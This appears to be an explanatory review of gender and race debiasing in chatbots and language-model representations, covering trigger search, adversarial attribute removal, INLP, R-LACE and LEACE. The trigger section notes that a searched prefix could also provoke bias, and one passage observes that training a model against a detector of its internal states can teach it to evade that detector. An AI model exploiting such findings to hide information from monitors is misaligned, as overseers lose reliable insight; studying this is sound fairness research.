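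Some of the other results are easier to achieve than they look. In the main comparison, the labelled models were given labels for the kinds of gender words in the human reply, so they could be expected to match its gender balance best. In real use, a developer has to choose the label. Counting words also misses many gendered terms, and Dinan and colleagues note that their lists lack "hag" and "wench", both common in LIGHT. *Does Gender Matter?* argues that such counts confuse bias with reasonable differences between genders.

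The two groups also had opposite goals. The human evaluation in *Queens are Powerful too* treats it as a success when readers cannot tell the gender, whereas Debiased-Chat trains its chatbot to make the gender recognisable. Each system would do poorly by the other's standard, even if neither produced any insults.

### Searching for a phrase that changes the bias

In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) searched for a *trigger*, a short string of words to place before the user's message, without changing the data or the model's weights. The search starts from a string such as "the the the the the the" and uses the model's gradients to replace one piece at a time, keeping changes that improve the objective.

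For two groups, the mitigation objective raises the probability of positive and neutral descriptions of both and lowers the probability of negative ones. In simplified form, it is

$$\max_{t} \sum_{d}\big[F(\text{positive}, d, t) + F(\text{neutral}, d, t) - F(\text{negative}, d, t)\big],$$

where $F$ is the total log-probability of a set of example descriptions after trigger $t$ and a mention of group $d$. A related objective makes descriptions of one group worse and of the other better, which shows how easily someone could provoke the bias.

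Sheng and colleagues measured *regard*, which is how a text affects people's view of the person it describes. Regard can differ from sentiment. For example, a sentence about someone "known for his kindness" who died alone is sad but shows high regard. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the mitigation trigger narrowed the gap in negative regard between "the man" and "the woman". It also narrowed the gaps for race and sexual orientation.

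Their main dialogue test used first names associated with Black and white Americans. Replies from DialoGPT, a chatbot built on GPT-2, had an average regard of 0.30 for the Black names and 0.37 for the white ones. Adding a trigger raised these scores to 0.53 and 0.52, and it worked almost equally well on names not used in the search for the trigger. Regard rose for both groups, whereas Debiased-Chat did not increase positive replies for both groups on Twitter.

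The original gap is less certain than the paper's p-value of about $10^{-114}$ implies. When Sheng and colleagues divided the names at random, the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.03. A gap of 0.07 is about 2.3 times that, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

A trigger also changes the topic of the response. The trigger for DialoGPT began with "MIT". When asked what Shanice was known for, the chatbot had suggested fighting, but with the trigger it called her a professor at MIT. This answer is kinder, but it comes from the trigger rather than from anything about Shanice. *ROBBIE* (2023) later used the same kind of trigger search as one of its mitigation methods, with a classifier labeling the model's own outputs as desirable or undesirable.

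### Debiasing current language models

The size of current models has changed which methods are practical. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* that retraining on balanced data has become too expensive for many uses, and that recent work has mostly turned to prompts. A developer can tell the model to ignore gender, or have it check its first answer for bias and then answer again. In a long conversation, these extra instructions and answers add computation to every turn.

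Other methods act while the model generates text. Self-Debias (2021) runs the model twice, once normally and once with a prefix that encourages bias. If the prefix makes "nurse" much more likely after "The woman worked as a", the method lowers the probability of "nurse" in the normal output.

In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) change the model's weights directly. For a sentence such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", they compute the weight changes that would make "she" more likely and those that would make "he" more likely, then subtract one from the other. This cancels what the two have in common and leaves the part related to gender. A small network learns to compress this information into one number between −1 and 1 and to turn such a number back into a weight change.

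To debias a model, they add a change of this kind and look for a setting that reduces bias without damaging the model's general ability. They tried 240 settings for each of seven models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. They got their best results on gender bias by combining this change with an older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier to detect gender in the model's representations and removes the directions the classifier uses.

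Lin and colleagues fix the values of a few neurons just before the model chooses a word, without changing its weights. They first find words that lead the model to guess a gender, such as "nurturing" for Llama-3.1. They then score each neuron by how much it contributes to $1/H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the guess. Since $1/H$ is 3.1 for a 90/10 guess and 1.4 for an even one, high-scoring neurons are those that make the model more certain. Debiased-Chat's adversary was meant to use entropy in the same way, with an even prediction as the goal. Lin and colleagues report less bias in three language models, with little loss of general performance.

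Researchers in this field still use adversaries. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert used one in 2026, though for a hate-speech classifier rather than a chatbot. *Acmite* (2026) reduces gender bias using mutual information, the quantity that AIM used to make replies more relevant.

The measures have changed less than the methods. Lin and colleagues define one of their two goals as

$$P_\theta(y \mid \text{prompt about a man}) \approx P_\theta(y \mid \text{prompt about a woman})$$

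for every output $y$. This is stricter than the test with paired messages, which compares only average scores. Taken literally, it rules out using "he" for a man and "she" for a woman, so the chatbot with merged word vectors would come closer to meeting it than Debiased-Chat. Their second goal is that a word such as "doctor" should not make the model favour one gender.

The method was tested on StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than one that goes against the stereotype. The ideal score is 50%. The score can show that a model no longer assumes doctors are men, but it doesn't measure whether a chatbot is ruder when talking about a woman.

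## Does adversarial training remove an attribute or only hide it from one classifier?

An encoder has removed an attribute $z$ from its representation $h$ when knowing $h$ does not change the odds of any value of $z$:

$$P(z \mid h) = P(z).$$

If an attribute has been removed, no classifier can predict it better than by always guessing its most common value. Adversarial training aims for this result but checks it against only one classifier, the adversary, which can fail even when the attribute remains. The adversary may be out of date because the encoder keeps changing, as probably happened in the style-transfer models of Subramanian and colleagues. It may also be too simple to recognise the pattern, however long it trains.

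Suppose a sentence's representation consists of two numbers, and these four cases are equally common:

| First number | Second number | Sentence is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a woman |
| −1 | −1 | a woman |
| 1 | −1 | a man |
| −1 | 1 | a man |

Suppose an encoder maps women's sentences to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and men's to (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with all four pairs equally common. A linear adversary converts a weighted sum of the two numbers into a probability that the sentence is a woman's. Any weights that raise the sum for (1, 1) lower it by the same amount for (−1, −1), which also represents a woman's sentence. Confident mistakes increase the loss more than confident correct answers reduce it, so the adversary minimises its loss by setting both weights to zero and predicting 50% for every sentence. Its loss is then 0.69, the same as for guessing, and the encoder gets no gradient from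 it. But a small non-linear network can identify the gender every time, because the two numbers form an XOR pattern in which their product is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

### Testing with a new classifier

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested adversarial training on tweets, using post-hoc classifiers trained only after the encoder was frozen. They trained recurrent encoders to predict either a tweet's emoji-based sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while a gradient-reversed adversary was trained to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age.

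The race labels for about 176,000 tweets were estimated automatically from each author's location and wording. The gender and age labels came from a collection of tweets by 436 users, whose profiles annotators had checked. Both values of each attribute were equally common, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The post-hoc classifier had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets.

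During training, the adversaries' accuracy stayed close to 50%. In the test of race and sentiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but the classifier trained afterward reached 56.0%.

| Main task | Attribute | Post-hoc accuracy without adversary | Post-hoc accuracy with adversary | Main-task accuracy, without / with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
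| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

The adversary removed more than half of the recoverable signal in one case (from 14.5 to 6.0 points above guessing) but only about a sixth for gender. Accuracy for race rose to 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had not seen.

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 helped with gender and age in some settings, but never with race on the sentiment task. Giving the adversary five times its normal weight produced the lowest post-hoc accuracy in these tests, 53.2% for age, but cut main-task accuracy from 72.5% to 69.0%. At the same weight, the sentiment classifier did not learn its task. Using five adversaries with different starting weights reduced post-hoc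 accuracy for race to 54.8%, but two gave 57.4%, worse than a single adversary. With ten, the model could not learn the main task. Periodically resetting the adversary's weights did not help.

The problem was greater when race and sentiment were correlated, as attributes and tasks often are in practice. In that case, the post-hoc classifier identified race 73.5% of the time without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% without an adversary to 76.8% with one and 71.5% with five.

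### Does the leftover signal carry over to new text?

A post-hoc classifier can learn coincidental patterns in one set of tweets. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* by training classifiers for age and gender on the original Twitter collection and applying them to other data. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent, without and with an adversary.

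| Test data | Age, without / with | Gender, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.9 / 53.5 | 56.8 / 53.7 |
| Tweets by 100 other people | – | 50.9 / 52.6 |
| Another Twitter collection | – | 51.6 / 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 / 55.1 | 50.9 / 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 / 50.3 | 50.4 / 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 / 50.2 | 50.3 / 48.3 |

Most of the signal disappeared outside the original collection. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had relied on correlations specific to that sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new text. They also showed 28 people the tweets that the classifiers had labelled most confidently, and the people could not reliably guess the writers' gender.

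However, this test measures whether one classifier's rule still works on new text, not whether the new representations contain the attribute. A classifier trained on labelled blog posts might find a different pattern. The rule also failed to transfer for encoders trained without an adversary, whose post-hoc accuracy for age fell from 67.9% to about 51%, so the near-50% figures cannot show that adversarial training worked. Even in the original collection, the classifiers stayed significantly above chance on authors they had not seen.

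Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had found a signal in new tweets. They say their results do not affect the earlier paper's main finding that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute. They question how much can be inferred about bias in general from a leftover signal in one sample.

### What remained in Debiased-Chat's features

Liu and colleagues tested a new linear classifier on 5,000 sentences each from Twitter and Reddit. It identified gender from Debiased-Chat's semantic vector 68% of the time on Twitter and 60% on Reddit, which they describe as "just slightly higher than random guess".

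The paper does not report the gender balance of its sentences, so it is unclear how far these results are above chance. If half the Twitter sentences were about women, 68% accuracy would be about 25 standard errors above chance and a larger leftover signal than any in Elazar and Goldberg's four main tests. If 60% of the Reddit sentences were about men, always answering "man" would do as well as the classifier.

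A non-linear classifier might find more gender information, since this one had the same simple structure as the adversary the autoencoder learned to defeat. In Liu and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of 800 sentences, the semantic vectors for men and women look evenly mixed. But if the classes are balanced, 68% accuracy is above chance, so the vectors still carry gender information that the plot doesn't show.

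These tests used human sentences. The paper does not report a post-hoc test on the chatbot's own replies, so it is unknown how much gender information remains in their semantic vectors.

### Deleting the directions that a linear classifier uses

An alternative is to leave the encoder alone and edit its representations afterwards. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute and takes the direction $w$, scaled to length 1, along which the classifier separates the groups. It then removes that direction from every representation:

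$$h \leftarrow h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

The classifier can no longer predict the attribute, but another one may be able to by using a different direction, so INLP repeats the step until new linear classifiers do no better than chance. Each classifier trains on fixed representations, which avoids the adversarial training problem of representations changing while the classifier learns.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of their method to GloVe word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing words associated with men from words associated with women fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. They therefore recommend passing the edited vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

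INLP may remove more than it needs to. *R-LACE*, from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looks for the most damaging directions to remove:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{P} \sum_n \ell\big(z_n,\ \theta^\top P h_n\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, and $P$ removes a fixed number of directions. This is the adversarial objective with a restricted opponent, because $P$ can delete directions but cannot rearrange the representation. With a slight relaxation of what $P$ may do, the game becomes convex for one side and concave for the other, which makes it much easier to solve than a game between two neural networks. On GloVe, removing one direction was enough to reduce linear classifiers to guessing, while INLP had not achieved this after 20. Non-linear classifiers still exceeded 90%.

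The researchers also compared these methods with gradient reversal on short biographies, where the main task was to predict a person's profession. The *recognition gap* in the table measures how differently the system recognises men and women who have the same profession, averaged across professions, with zero meaning equal treatment.

| System | Gender, new classifier | Profession | Recognition gap |
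|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, weights unchanged | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| With INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| With R-LACE, one direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| BERT, trained on the task | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
| With R-LACE, one direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |
| With gradient reversal, linear adversary | 99.2% | 84.9% | 0.124 |
| With gradient reversal, non-linear adversary | 99.6% | 84.9% | 0.128 |

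Always guessing the more common gender is correct 53.5% of the time. The adversaries' accuracy fell close to chance during training, but new classifiers identified gender almost perfectly, and more often than when the model was trained without gradient reversal. In general, training a model against a detector of its internal states can teach the model to evade that detector while keeping the information the detector was meant to find.

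### Making the averages equal

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor of an attribute can beat the best constant prediction, under any convex loss, if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute.

A linear score's average for a group depends only on the group's average representation, so if two groups have the same average representation, every linear score has the same average for both. With a convex loss, variation around that average cannot lower the expected loss, so a linear classifier can do no better than ignore the representation. This also explains the XOR example, where the average representation is (0, 0) for both women and men.

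LEACE edits the representations to meet this condition while changing them as little as possible. For an attribute with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two group averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the representation vary together. If the matrix can be inverted, the formula is

$$r(h) = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

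The fraction averages exactly 1 more in one group than in the other, so subtracting that multiple of $\delta$ closes the gap. This doesn't require training a classifier, so there is no adversarial game to stabilise. The guarantee holds exactly for the data used to calculate the averages, but only approximately for new data. In the XOR example, $\delta$ is already zero, so LEACE would leave the representations unchanged and a non-linear classifier would still identify the gender in every example. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) used group averages in an earlier method. One projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

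In Belrose and colleagues' test on biographies, LEACE cut the recognition gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing almost two-thirds of the improvement, while accuracy recovered only to 78.1%.

They also applied LEACE at every layer of LLaMA and Pythia language models to erase part of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. Erasing an attribute can therefore make a model's predictions much worse when the model relies on that attribute to predict words. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) used LEACE as a research tool to erase information from language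 models about whether something is politically inclined.

### When the attribute is correlated with the task

Methods that train a classifier to find an attribute assume that the classifier uses only that attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption can fail even when the attribute's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. If features of the main task also separate the hardest examples, the classifier can use them to widen the gap between the two groups, which standard training favors.

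For example, let the first number in a representation be positive for doctors and negative for nurses, and the second be positive for men and negative for women. A profession classifier that reads only the first number is fair. If most doctors in the data are men, a gender classifier may use both numbers and find the direction (0.6, 0.8). One INLP step then has this effect on two doctors:

| Doctor | Before | After |
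|---|---|---|
| Man | (1, 3) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Woman | (1, −3) | (2.08, −1.56) |

The profession classifier has not changed, but it now labels the man a nurse, so a step meant to remove gender has made a fair classifier unfair. More steps don't undo the damage and can eventually erase everything in the representation. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, INLP removed more of the useful information as the correlation grew, until the main classifier did no better than chance.

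Adversarial training can also lead an encoder to keep some of the unwanted attribute. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the encoder must compress profession and gender into one number. If the number depends only on profession, profession can be predicted perfectly and the adversary predicts gender with 50% accuracy. A number that also depends partly on gender can give the same two accuracies while separating the professions by a wider margin, so training leads the encoder to use it. On most of their datasets, adversarial training left about as much of the unwanted attribute as ordinary training did.

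LEACE needs no classifier, but it cannot avoid the effects of correlation. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that no linear method can. Suppose that 80% of the men in a dataset are doctors and 20% are nurses, compared with 30% and 70% of the women. Suppose also that, within each profession, men and women have the same average representation, so a linear classifier cannot tell male doctors from female ones. The difference between the averages for all men and all women is then

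$$(0.8 - 0.3)\,(m_{\text{doctor}} - m_{\text{nurse}}),$$

where $m$ is the average for each profession. LEACE makes this difference zero, which would require doctors and nurses to have the same average too. A linear classifier could then no longer predict profession. The eraser must either give up all linear information about profession or leave gender detectable among people with the same profession.

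LEACE hides gender across all the biographies, but the recognition gap is measured between men and women in the same profession. This may explain why the gap returned when Belrose and colleagues retrained their classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this mismatch in 2020 and trained each INLP classifier for their biography experiment on a single, randomly chosen profession.

The version of LEACE by He and colleagues equalises the averages within each task category, though the task label itself may still reveal something about the attribute. They tested it on images, not text. After ordinary LEACE, the attribute remained detectable within task categories in all four image models tested on faces. On chest X-rays, their version recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost in diagnosing a collapsed lung, and the presence of a chest tube was about as hard to detect within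 each diagnosis as it was after ordinary LEACE.

Correlation also makes the post-hoc test harder to interpret. In the example with doctors and nurses, a classifier can predict gender better than chance from profession alone. A score above chance therefore does not prove that the encoder kept a separate signal for gender, unless the test data are balanced, as Elazar and Goldberg's were.

### Clean representations and fair behaviour

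Making an attribute undetectable in a representation does not guarantee fair decisions. In the biography experiment, R-LACE cut the accuracy of gender classifiers on the task-trained BERT from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the recognition gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117.

Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, found the same problem with adversarial training. Their baseline wrongly labelled 8.9% of tweets in African-American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of other tweets. Two adversarial methods reduced the accuracy of most dialect classifiers from 83% to below 35%, but left the rates at 8.7% and 3.8% with one method and 8.9% and 4.4% with the other. (Reversing such consistently wrong answers could still recover the dialect.)

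The methods worked better when Iftimie and Zinn gave both dialects the same mix of normal, abusive and hateful tweets in training. The gap between the dialects in how often tweets were wrongly labelled abusive was 5.8 percentage points without an adversary and 3.9 or 2.7 with one, depending on the method. Gradient reversal gave the smaller gap, but overall accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.9%, and the gap narrowed partly because the classifier wrongly labelled more tweets as abusive in the dialect that had fewer such errors.

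Measures of bias in word vectors have a similar weakness. A common one, WEAT, compares how close words for careers, science or the family are to men's and women's names. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared WEAT scores with the bias of systems built on the vectors, for several tasks and languages. The two were positively correlated only in very restricted settings. Elsewhere, the correlation was absent or negative.

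Later work suggests that part of the mismatch came from the measures. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from the applications. It found moderate to high correlations for systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or none for hate-speech detection. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the pronoun systems' F1 scores differed by about 0.1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong correlation between an internal measure and behaviour disappeared when the researchers calculated the internal measure on a different dataset.

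Talukdar and colleagues (2026) also use gradient reversal as an indirect remedy in their hate-speech system, because they cannot directly optimise the fairness of the explanations. Their full system was 8.9 percentage points more accurate than BERT, but it also used a stronger base model and learned from human explanations. The gain therefore does not contradict their finding that increasing only the adversary's weight modestly reduced classification performance.

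Behaviour can also improve while the attribute remains detectable. Debiased-Chat passed most of its paired-message tests even though the autoencoder that guided its training may have left gender in the semantic vector. A chatbot can use that information to choose the right pronoun without doing harm, provided the rest of the reply is equally polite. Testing whether it treats men and women differently therefore requires comparing its replies, because a post-hoc classifier can only show that information about gender remains.
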